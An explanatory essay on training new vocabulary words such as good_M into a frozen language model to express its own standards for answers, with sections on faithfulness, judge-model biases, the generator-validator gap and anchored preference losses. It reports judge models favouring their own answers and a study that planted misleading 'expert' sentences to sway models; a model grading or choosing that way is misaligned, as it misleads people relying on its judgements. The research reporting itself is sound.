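# Learned words for a language model's own standards of a good answer, and how to test whether they are faithful

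## What a learned word for a model's own standards is

A language model is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a text, and it writes an answer by repeating that step. It can also grade an answer by outputting a score, such as a number from 1 to 5. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) had Gemma, a small open model, answer the same instructions several times and score its own answers. They then added a new word, good_M (M for machine), to Gemma's vocabulary and trained the word so that asking for a good_M answer would produce the sort of answer Gemma had scored highly.

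Good_M is a learned word, or neologism, which is a new vocabulary item that researchers train while keeping the rest of the model fixed. A learned word is appealing because, unlike a column of scores, it can be used in ordinary sentences. People can ask for an answer that is "extremely good_M", or good_M but short, and they can ask the model what the word means. It is less obvious what such a word would have to do to show that it captures the model's standards.

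### How a new word gets into a model

A language model computes with numbers, so it represents each item in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. The model stores these embeddings in a table. When a word occurs in a prompt, the model looks up the word's embedding and uses it in the rest of the computation. Adding a word to the vocabulary means adding one more embedding to the table.

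The version of Gemma that Hewitt and colleagues used has about two billion other numbers, called parameters. They froze all of these, so training changed only the new embedding. The model therefore processes a prompt without the new word exactly as it did before. Any effect the word has must also come through mechanisms the model already had, although the procedure doesn't determine which ones.

The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has an instruction x that contains the new word, and two answers to it, one marked as chosen (y_c) and the other as rejected (y_r). Training searches for the embedding E_w that gives the lowest average loss L(x, y_c, y_r) over all the pairs. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

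Researchers never give the model a definition of the word. A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), traces this approach to the linguist J. R. Firth's distributional hypothesis, which holds that the contexts a word occurs in fix its meaning. For a learned word, the contexts are the preference pairs, so the word comes to stand for whatever best separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, whether or not the researchers had that in mind.

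### Why not just say "good"?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim state as a premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. The case for coining a new word for good answers, when English already has one, rests on this premise. Theyborrow a picture from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, with a space H of human concepts and a space M of machine concepts. Some concepts lie in the overlap, while others belong only to people (H − M) or only to machines (M − H). Hewitt and colleagues add that careful inspection would reveal differences even in the overlap, so a model's notion of sentiment or of high-quality code is at best similar to the human one.

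The deeplearning.ai article *Been Kim* describes a simple case from vision, in which a team at the University of Tübingen found that neural networks respond more to an elephant's skin texture than to its outline. The best evidence for concepts that only machines have comes from board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised the commentators and Lee Sedol with its 37th move in a game against Lee, which it won. Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without human games. They picked out concepts that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and showed example positions to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters then found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, so they had learned something of the concepts.

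It is less clear how far this carries over to language models. AlphaZero had no human teacher, but a language model learns from human writing, so its concepts may lie closer to ours. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 everyday items in 34 categories. The models' embeddings sorted the items into roughly the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged about 0.45, and about 0.55 at the best layer of each network. The models did much worse on typicality, the human sense that an orange is a better example of a fruit than a squash is. Most of their correlations with human typicality ratings fell below 0.2. These results fit the premise, which predicts categories with similar boundaries but different internal structure. However, the study covered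 only nouns, and a model's standards for answers could be closer to ours or further away.

Hewitt and colleagues reject the objection that the gap will close by itself as models grow. They argue that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still alter a model's response drastically, in ways people cannot reason about, and that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap. But superhuman performance does not seem to me enough to show that a machine has concepts people lack. Schut and colleagues themselves list raw computing power as one possible source of superhuman ability, and a machine could have that ability just by calculating further than people do.

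However, Good_M requires much less than the general premise. A model's ratings need only give some property of an answer more or less weight than a human reader would. Researchers can check this one model at a time.

### Two directions

If human and machine concepts differ, communication has to run both ways. In one direction (H → M), people teach a machine one of their concepts. Hewitt and colleagues did this with length. Gemma never complied on the test instructions when asked in plain English for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, but many more answers met the limit when a learned word replaced "ensure". They also trained a word for diversity, which made Gemma's guesses much more varied when it was told to pick a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma picks 5 and 7 so often that 100 tries would include a randomly chosen target only about 20% of the time, while ten uniformly random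 guesses would include it 69% of the time.

In the other direction (M → H), people try to learn a concept from the machine, and good_M is one such concept. The training procedure is the same, but the preferences come from a different source. A researcher who trains a word for length can check whether training worked by counting the words in the output. Researchers have no known answer to check good_M against, because they train the word to find out what the model's standard of good is.

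A researcher who finds something in a model that behaves a bit like goodness, and calls it "good", will tend to assume that the rest of the human meaning applies too. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, complained of this habit in 1976. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he says that a programmer who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. The essay *Truly Part of You* recounts another of his examples, in which a program's entry stating that happiness is a state of mind looks like knowledge until someone renames "state of mind" to "G1073".

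Hewitt and colleagues make the same argument about the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text. They suggest calling it sentiment_M as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. Good_M partly supports this, since Gemma tended to give refusals low scores even where refusing was warranted. The label is still a compromise, because it keeps the English word "good", which McDermott would presumably have removed. Using the M also presupposes that training has captured the machine's concept and not some by-product of the training pairs.

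### Four claims about a learned word

A score from 1 to 5 is one way of getting a preference out of a model. Asking it to choose between two answers is another, and so is comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. Each of these yields an elicited judgement. Behind them is the model's internal evaluation, meaning whatever in the computation produces its judgements. The properties of an answer on which the judgement depends, with their weights, are the model's criteria. Someone who says that good_M "means what the model thinks is good" could be making any of four claims:

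1. Control: the word changes the model's answers in the intended direction.
2. Agreement: the word fits the model's judgements of answers that it did not produce.
3. Engagement: the word acts through the computation behind those judgements.
4. Description: the account of the word that people read matches the word.

Suppose a model scores answers purely on whether they are correct, but tends to use numbered steps on questions it can handle, so that in nearly every preference pair the chosen answer has steps and the rejected one has none. Training may then produce a word that means "numbered steps". When an instruction includes the word, the model writes steps, and the answer is often correct because the model can handle most of the questions. So the word has control. Now suppose somebody else writes two answers, a correct one in a single sentence and a wrong one in six numbered steps. The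 model scores the correct answer higher, but putting the word in the instruction raises the probability of the wrong one, so agreement fails. Engagement also fails, because the word affects layout and has no connection with checking correctness. If the model, asked what the word means, replies "warm and encouraging", a reader who believes it will be wrong about both the word and the scores.

The example is invented, but researchers have found real cases of each kind of gap. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a new token on definitions of hallucination, the confident invention of facts, again with the model frozen. Telling the model to avoid what the token stood for reduced hallucinated answers to quiz questions, mainly because the model declined to answer more often. Someone who saw only the label might have guessed that the model had become better at telling fact from invention.

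Engagement is the hardest of the four to establish, because an effect on the output can have many causes inside the model. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) planted a sentence in multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had concluded in favour of a particular wrong option. In three models this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models used the planted sentence again when they explained their choice. In the strongest case, a direction in one model's internal activity tracked the planted option closely, and editing the activity along it shifted the computation of the explanation. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the direction encoded. The models may still have used the sentence by some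 other route. Similarly, a learned word's effect on the scores is weak evidence of engagement until it is compared with the effect of an embedding trained on scrambled preferences.

A description can pass a test and still mislead readers. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked the model for synonyms, one of which was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" shortened the model's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, but no English speaker would have taken the word to mean "brief". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, find a related problem in a method that converts a model's internal state into an English description and back into a state. Training rewards descriptions that allow the original state to be recovered. They argue that a description can contain enough information to identify the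 state and still give a false account of what the state does.

Faithfulness is agreement between a label or description and the criteria the model uses. To learn a model's criteria from a description of good_M, a reader needs the description to match the word and the word to match the model's judgements. Even an excellent description of a word that means "numbered steps" would not describe the criteria of a model that scores for correctness. Engagement matters most when the answers change. If a word agrees with the model's scores on familiar answers because it tracks a correlate of quality, it will stop agreeing when that correlation fails, whereas a word that works through the evaluation itself is more likely to keep matching the scores.

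### What the authors count as success

On faithfulness, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim write, "Neologisms do not solve this problem; instead, they provide a new way to evaluate." They count a new word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, for example to control the machine, and perhaps if the machine can use it in return. If good_M matches the human notion of good except for length, a user can ask for short good_M answers, and anyone can check whether the answers are short and of high quality. In *Beyond interpretability*, an earlier talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Kim similarly said that a shared language with AI would not be perfect but would be useful.

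The same group's follow-up paper warns that a model's descriptions of its learned words "may be unrelated or hallucinated", and Hewitt's summary of the project, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, says that nobody has yet established when such self-description works. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, discuss learned words as one step towards models that explain themselves to people in conversation. They accept that this approach may give up completeness for interactivity, and that methods which inspect a model's internals may be better for high-stakes safety work, especially if the model might be deceptive.

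Someone who wants better answers can reasonably judge a learned word by whether it is useful. By that standard, the word for numbered steps would succeed with any user who likes numbered steps, even if the model's scores depended on something else. But someone who wants to predict how the model will grade answers written by people or other models needs the word to agree with the model's judgements, so the first step is to establish what those judgements are.

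## Finding out which answers the model prefers

Besides using scores, choices and probabilities, researchers can try to read a model's preference between two answers from its hidden states, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. These methods often disagree, so a word that matches a model's scores may not match its choices, and researchers can't choose a method just because it uses the fewest resources.

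Much of the evidence comes from research on judge models, which are language models that grade answers written by themselves or by other models.

### Scores

To score an answer, a model reads it without seeing the others and outputs a number. Seven answers need only seven scores, while comparing every pair would take 21 comparisons. However, the scores tend to bunch together. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine models graded one another's answers, and the average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, at the top of the scale.

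When scores bunch together, many answers tie, and a tie gives no preference pair. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the example of eight answers, six of which score 0.8 while the others score 0.6 and 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 are ties. In their experiments, a judge checked answers against a list of criteria, using either true/false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings reduced ties in all eight settings but did not reliably improve the judgements. One of the two judge models became less accurate in all four of its settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. A finer scale therefore gives more preference pairs, but some of the new pairs may not reflect a real difference.

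*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also lists length among the documented biases of judge models, which can rate longer answers higher whatever their quality. This is a defect for users, but it is relevant to studying the model's standards because a model whose ratings depend on length has length among its criteria, at least when it is rating.

### Choices between two answers

Asking for a winner removes most ties, but it can also produce a verdict where the model has hardly any preference. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 questions with two good answers each, and repeated every comparison 50 times. The flip rate is the share of repeats that differ from the most common verdict:

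flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N

Here n_A, n_B and n_tie count the verdicts for each answer and for a tie, and N is the number of repeats. The flip rate averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but for each model, 8 of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20%. When the same models scored the answers one at a time, the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so flip rates should be lower where one answer is clearly better. But answers that one model writes to the same instruction are often closely matched too.

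The order of the answers can also affect which one the model picks. One model, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan reads as a preference for whichever answer comes first. This is hard to interpret because the procedure also shuffled the order between repeats. If the label A stayed with the same answer throughout, the model may have preferred that answer regardless of its position. A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by showing each pair in both orders and keeping only the verdicts where the model picks the same answer both times.

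### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to 24 language models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values it put first. To measure revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which the possible actions served different values. They ranked the values by each measure and computed the correlation between the rankings.

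The correlation depended heavily on whether a model could decline to choose. When both sets of questions forced a choice, it was about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because the ranking then left out comparisons on which the model had no firm view. When models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. These models declined so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking, so the low correlations don't show that they act against their stated values.

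Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably make the model's choices match its ranking, and for the Claude models it made the match worse. The study concerns values rather than the quality of answers, but it is relevant to good_M. A procedure that never lets the model answer "neither" will record a preference in every comparison, and training good_M on those preferences will give the weak ones the same weight as the strong ones.

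### Probabilities and hidden states

A researcher can compute how likely a model is to write a given answer without asking it to rate the answer. The result is a continuous number, so two answers almost never tie. But it measures what the model tends to produce, which depends on many things besides quality. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so it usually shrinks as the answer gets longer. Total probability therefore tends to favour short answers, while ratings tend to favour long ones. Dividing by length helps, but common phrases still have an advantage over rare ones.

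Researchers can also ask the model whether an answer is good and compute the probability that it outputs "Yes". Like a score, this probability is a judgement that depends on how the researcher words the question, but it can separate two answers that would both have received a 4.

Researchers usually read a preference from a model's hidden states, its internal numbers, by training a small classifier called a probe on them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes probes for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers had each model choose repeatedly between two tasks, estimated from the choices how much it favoured each task, and trained the probe to predict this from the hidden states. They tested the probe on tasks it had not seen and checked whether pushing the hidden states in the direction it had found changed the model's choices. They conclude that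 the direction represents an evaluation. The models chose between tasks to carry out, so the result may not extend to judging finished answers.

A probe of this kind learns from the model's choices and can inherit their faults, so it is not an independent source of preferences. It is more useful as evidence of engagement, the claim that a word acts through the computation behind the model's judgements. Probes are also easy to overrate. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) first reported that a simple probe could pick the reply people preferred in 84.5% of pairs. Some of the test data had been derived from pairs in the training data, and the corrected figure is about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

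### The generator-validator gap

Much of the disagreement between these methods comes down to a difference between producing and approving. A model acts as a generator when it writes an answer and as a validator when it judges one. The generator-validator gap is the disagreement between the two. (Some authors use the term for a difference in ability. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, found that as models improve, their accuracy at checking answers to hard questions rises faster than their accuracy at answering them.)

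*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Gemma-2-2B, which is about the size of the model behind good_M. When asked whether a poodle is a mammal, the model favours "Yes", but "mammal" is an unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". Conversely, "fruit" is the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but the model answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

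To measure the gap, they compute two numbers for each question and candidate answer. Both are log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

- generator: l_G = log [ P(answer) / (1 − P(answer)) ]
- validator: l_V = log [ P(Yes) / P(No) ]

P(answer) is the probability that the model starts its reply with the first token (word or piece of a word) of the candidate answer. P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities that it replies Yes or No when asked whether the candidate is correct. The measure of consistency is the correlation between l_G and l_V over all the candidates, so a low correlation means a large gap. Earlier work mostly checked whether the model judged its own top answers correct. The correlation also covers answers the model would rarely write, which matters when it has to grade other people's work.

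The correlation for Gemma-2-2B was 0.764 on naming the category a thing belongs to. But a model that can tell right answers from wrong ones will score well here, since both numbers will be higher for the right ones. The correlation was 0.548 among the correct answers alone and 0.451 among the incorrect ones. It was only 0.194 among correct answers to trivia questions, and 0.061 among the correct final words of passages. These lower figures are more relevant to good_M, because a preference pair often consists of two acceptable answers. The overall correlation for the category task also varied with the wording, from 0.536 to 0.780 across three other pairs of prompts.

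Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) then trained the model to close the gap. Their method, also called RankAlign, takes two question-answer pairs and trains the validator to rank them in the same order as the generator does. It raised the correlations greatly but sometimes hurt performance badly. On trivia, the share of correct answers that Gemma-2-2B approved fell from 63.7% to 39.8%, and the model also became much worse at ranking correct answers highly when generating.

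In July 2026 a partly overlapping team argued in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that the two numbers shouldn't be expected to match. They point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct answers to a question. A good validator should approve both, but a good generator will usually write the more common one, because an answer's probability depends on how often people say it as well as how correct it is.

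They derive a correction by imagining a rational agent that is unsure which answers are correct. Let p_V be the probability the agent gives to an answer's being correct. Let p_G be the probability that it produces the answer when asked for a correct one, and p_G′ the probability that it produces the same answer when asked for an incorrect one. If the agent never knowingly breaks the request, then

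p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) × r

The factor r compares how likely the agent is to pick this answer when it believes the answer is wrong and wants a wrong one with how likely it is to pick it when it believes the answer is right and wants a right one. If a phrase is equally common in both situations, r is 1, and taking logarithms shows that log p_G − log p_G′ should match the validator's log-odds. "Myocardial infarction" is an unlikely reply to a request for a correct answer and a very unlikely reply to a request for an incorrect one, so the subtraction removes the penalty for being rare. Nobody can measure r directly, and real models are not rational agents, so the correction has to be tested in practice.

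A version that takes less compute subtracts the answer's log-probability with no question before it. This raised the correlation for Gemma-2-9b-it on following detailed instructions from 0.163 to 0.440, with no training, so some of the apparent gap was due to how often people use a phrase. On a coding test with Gemma-4-31b-it, however, the same method lowered the correlation from 0.341 to 0.224, while asking for an incorrect answer raised it slightly, to 0.385.

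The team's training method, FLORA, moves the corrected generator score toward ranking answers the way the validator does, which is the reverse of what RankAlign does. The table shows the correlations before and after each kind of training, using the better of FLORA's two versions for each task.

| Training method | Task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankAlign | Naming a category | Gemma-2-2B | 0.764 | 0.942 |
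| RankAlign | Replacing a word in context | Gemma-2-2B | 0.584 | 0.766 |
| RankAlign | Final word of a passage (correct answers only) | Gemma-2-2B | 0.061 | 0.600 |
| RankAlign | Trivia (correct answers only) | Gemma-2-2B | 0.194 | 0.568 |
| FLORA | Following instructions | Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.355 | 0.628 |
| FLORA | Writing code | Gemma-4-31b-it | 0.224 | 0.763 |
| FLORA | Naming a member of a category | Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.480 | 0.738 |

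FLORA's gains are real but probably smaller than they look. For code, the gain is measured from a baseline that the less compute-intensive correction had already lowered. For instructions, it is measured from 0.355, but the same paper elsewhere reports 0.440 for the untrained model. RankAlign scored 0.752 on naming members of a category, slightly better than FLORA. But FLORA maintained or improved the validator's accuracy in every setting, which RankAlign did not do in the earlier study.

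### Which judgements should the word match?

Training a learned word like good_M involves the model as both validator and generator. The model rates answers as a validator, and those ratings determine the preference pairs used to change what it writes as a generator. If the validator and generator disagree about which answers are good, "the model's criteria" could refer to the standards of either, so it is unclear which the word should be faithful to.

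Training a model to close the gap between its generator and validator doesn't help someone who wants to know the model's existing standards, because the training changes the model. It also requires choosing which of the two to treat as correct. RankAlign chooses the generator and FLORA chooses the validator, and the correlation alone doesn't show which choice is right.

A researcher can specify in advance the model, the exact prompt, the scale, the kind of answers to be judged, the number of repeats and how to combine them, and how to treat ties. "Faithful" then means faithful to judgements obtained in that way. This is enough for someone who wants to predict the grades a model will give in a particular grading system, since that system already fixes the prompt and the scale.

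A claim about what the model values in general needs more evidence. One option is to keep only the pairs of answers on which the model's scores, choices and probabilities agree. This would give cleaner data but favour easy cases, so the learned word might not capture much of how the model decides close ones. If hardly any pairs remained, the model probably has no single set of criteria for answers of that kind.

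### How steady are the ratings?

Small changes to the prompt can matter even within one method. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judge models by adding typos and line breaks to the prompt and replacing a few words with synonyms. They borrowed a method from educational testing that separates the quality of an exam question from the ability of the student. In their version, each answer has an underlying quality, and each wording of the prompt has its own thresholds for moving from one score to the next.

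Two standards applied to each judge's ratings. First, the ratings should be consistent across wordings, with how tightly each score groups answers of similar quality varying by at most 10%. Second, at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality should reflect real differences rather than error in the estimates. No judge met both standards on every criterion. On helpfulness, the criterion closest to how good an answer is, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o met both standards, and the other five models each failed at least one.

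When Choi and colleagues replaced a 3-point scale for the naturalness of dialogue with a 5-point one, the share of variation due to real differences rose from 57–87%, depending on the model, to 91–95%. A 7-point scale brought no consistent further gain. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise reports the best agreement with human graders on a scale from 0 to 5. But good_M is meant to show where the model differs from people, so agreement with them is the wrong target. It would be better to check whether the model ranks the same answers in the same order on several scales.

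*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that asking a model for separate scores, such as one for accuracy and one for clarity, doesn't work well as a way to learn its criteria. Judge models often apply a criterion differently from how the prompt defines it, and they confuse distinct criteria, such as fluency and relevance. If a high fluency score partly reflects relevance, the separate scores can't show how much each property affects the model's preferences. Researchers would have to vary these properties in the answers and estimate the weight of each from the model's overall judgements.

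### Favouring its own answers

Judge models may also give higher marks to their own work. This is hard to establish, because a model that rates its own answers highly may simply have written better answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate the two with a regression that uses human scores as the measure of quality. Leaving out adjustments for the judge's general leniency and the type of criterion, it is

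judge's score = β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a model from the same family wrote it)

β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, γ is the bonus for its own answers, and λ is the bonus for answers from related models. In the paper's example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

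The regression used 5,364 answers from nine models. Three trained people scored each answer on up to six criteria. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, two older Claude models gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Some judges also favoured answers from models in their own family.

The method measures an answer's quality by what people think of it, so its results can mislead when a model values a property that people ignore. If the model's own answers have a lot of that property, the regression would show self-preference even though the model applied its criteria evenly to everyone's answers. For a study of good_M, the model's preference for that property would be a finding rather than a bias to remove.

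Other designs depend less on human scores. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge favours its own inferior answer with how often it favours a similarly inferior answer from another model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task without correct answers and found that self-preference disappeared when judges weren't told who had made a selection. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's, whoever had really made it. Researchers eliciting preferences should therefore leave authorship out of the prompt.

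This problem is smaller when training good_M because the model wrote all the answers itself. A constant bonus for its own answers raises both members of a pair equally and cancels out. The problem returns when someone tests good_M on answers from people or other models.

### An invented example

Suppose a model writes seven answers to one instruction and scores them 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 5 and 4, leaning towards 4 as Gemma's ratings did. Of the 21 pairs, ten are ties. To get a clear difference, the researcher keeps only pairs at least two points apart. Only one pair meets this threshold, with the sixth answer (5) as chosen and the fourth (3) as rejected.

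The model then scores those two answers nine more times. The sixth gets a 4 every time, so its average over ten scores is 4.1. The fourth gets six 4s and three 5s, for an average of 4.2. The fourth now ranks above the sixth, but a difference of 0.1 is too small to justify that order either, so the researcher should probably treat the two answers as tied.

This can happen often, because picking the highest and lowest scores also selects the largest chance variations. If the model had no preference among its seven answers and independently gave each a 3 with probability 20%, a 4 with probability 60% and a 5 with probability 20%, the chance of getting at least one 5 and at least one 3 would be 1 − 2 × 0.8⁷ + 0.6⁷, or about 61%. Most instructions would therefore yield a pair that appears to show a clear preference where none exists.

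Real judges can be about this inconsistent. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times under identical conditions. It gave the same score all three times in 68.6% of cases, and the same version or versions scored highest each time for only 16 of the 39 tables.

The researcher can guard against this by picking pairs on one set of scores and confirming them on a fresh set. For choices between two answers, Yagubyan found that an average of 11 repeats was needed for the majority to match the verdict of 50 repeats with 95% probability. But repetition removes only random error. In a study of essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), judges gave consistent scores that were wrong in a direction particular to each judge, so averaging more scores gave a more precise estimate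 of the wrong value. In training, random reversals mostly cancel over many instructions and leave a weaker signal, but if a model reliably adds a point for length, length will become part of what the learned word means.

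## Training the word while the model stays fixed

To learn a word from preference pairs, a researcher needs an instruction that contains the word, a loss that compares the two answers, and a way to update only the word's embedding. Hewitt and colleagues introduced this method with Gemma 2B in their first paper. In the follow-up, they applied it to a newer, larger Gemma model and to human-defined concepts, such as brevity and flattery, for which they could check whether the word had worked.

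### From preference pairs to an embedding

The procedure has four steps:

1. Add a new item w to the vocabulary, with a new row in the embedding table.
2. Copy the embedding of an existing word into that row as a starting point.
3. Add a request containing the word to each instruction, such as "Give me a w answer."
4. Take a preference pair, compute how probable each answer is after this instruction, and change w's embedding slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeat this with further pairs.

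The fourth step uses every parameter in the model, because an embedding's effect on the answer depends on all the computation that follows it. The training program works backwards through that computation to find how a small change in each number of the embedding would change the loss. It then updates only the embedding's numbers. For their length and diversity words, Hewitt and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.02, far higher than is usual in training, because so few numbers were changing.

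Hewitt and colleagues started these words from the embedding of "Ensure". In the follow-up they started from "accurate" or "single", which have little to do with the concepts they wanted to teach. Traces of the starting word can still remain after training. One new word began as a copy of "single" and was trained to make Gemma use "like" as often as possible. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, the list included "solitary", "lone" and "single".

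### Why nothing changes when the word is absent

Because the rest of the model is frozen, it reads a prompt without the new word exactly as before, but adding a word could still affect what it writes. At each step the model computes a score z for every vocabulary item and converts the scores to probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Giving the new word a finite score would add a term to the sum and make every other word slightly less probable. Hewitt and colleagues set the score to minus infinity, which makes the extra term zero and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. As a result, Gemma can still read a request for a good_M answer, but it can't write in its reply that an answer is good_M.

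Soft prompting, an older method, also trains embeddings while the model stays frozen, but it puts them in front of every input, and nobody is meant to interpret them. A learned word appears only where a user puts it, and the user can negate it or combine it with other words. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) differs more because it adds a correction to the model's weight matrices, which it keeps small by building it from two thin matrices. While the correction is in place, every prompt passes through the altered weights, even if it is unrelated to the concept.

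Because the model is frozen, a learned word has to work through computation that already exists. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, show how this can happen for grammatical number. They taught two new nouns to models that accept both pictures and text. One noun appeared with pictures of a single creature and the other with pictures of several, and the captions were otherwise identical. They trained only the new embeddings, using 30 examples, and repeated the training from 50 random starting points.

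The models then chose the right verb form ("jumps" or "jump") more often than chance, although less often than for real nouns. The new nouns' embeddings had moved towards those of real singular and plural nouns. Before the models learned the new nouns, four methods were used to locate the mechanism behind number agreement, and these methods also worked on sentences containing the new nouns. This is good evidence that the new nouns engaged the existing mechanism, but number agreement is a simple grammatical feature. A model may have no such easily located mechanism for evaluating answers, and a word trained on ratings could work through something else.

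### The loss

The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training models on preference pairs. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, write it in terms of how far training has changed the probability of an answer y to an instruction x:

r(y) = β log [ p_θ(y | x) / p_θ0(y | x) ]

Here p_θ is the probability under the model being trained and p_θ0 is the probability before training. The constant β sets how strongly a given change counts. The DPO loss is

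−log σ( r(y_c) − r(y_r) )

where y_c and y_r are again the chosen and rejected answers, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). When z is 0, −log σ(z) is about 0.69. It approaches zero as z rises and grows almost in proportion as z falls, so a pair that training has already separated well has little further influence.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the change in the chosen answer's log-probability and the change in the rejected answer's. The loss falls if the chosen answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less, but it also falls if both become less probable and the rejected one drops by a larger factor. Hewitt and colleagues saw this second pattern in their early experiments, and the text Gemma produced degenerated. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so any probability both answers lose must go to other texts. DPO doesn't constrain which ones, and some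 may be gibberish.

This is not peculiar to learned words. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used DPO to train all of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probabilities of both answers tended to rise early in training and fall later. They proposed a family of "anchored" losses that also control whether each answer becomes more or less probable in absolute terms. Hewitt and colleagues use a variant called APO-up, which adds a second term to DPO:

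L = −log σ( β log [ p_θ(y_c | x) / p_θ(y_r | x) ] − β log [ p_θ0(y_c | x) / p_θ0(y_r | x) ] ) − log σ( β log [ p_θ(y_c | x) / p_θ0(y_c | x) ] )

The first term is the DPO loss, rearranged. It rewards increasing the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's from its value before training. The second term, the anchor, rewards increasing the probability of the chosen answer, so it penalises any solution in which both answers become less probable. Hewitt and colleagues report that the anchor made training much more stable.

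Both of their papers print a plus sign where the formula above has a minus before the second logarithm. The minus is correct. It follows from the DPO loss as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give it, and it matches the first paper's explanation that the benefit is relative to the original likelihood ratio. The plus is probably a misprint, but it would matter to anyone who copied the formula into code. Because the original ratio is a constant, the wrong sign would change how much each pair counts but wouldn't reverse the direction of training. Suppose the untrained model already gives the chosen answer a log-probability 50 higher than the rejected one. With β at 0.2, the plus sign would make σ's input 0.2 × (50 + 50) = 20 at the start, and the first term would be practically zero. Training would then depend mostly on pairs that the model orders incorrectly, and very little on those it already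 orders correctly.

### A worked example

This example uses β = 0.2, the value in the first paper, and an invented pair of answers. Before training, the chosen answer has a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −118. The table compares this starting point with two possible results of training.

| | Before training | Chosen rises, rejected falls | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen answer | −120 | −110 | −130 |
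| Log-probability of rejected answer | −118 | −119 | −148 |
| First term (DPO) | 0.693 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| Second term (anchor) | 0.693 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| Total loss | 1.386 | 0.232 | 2.145 |

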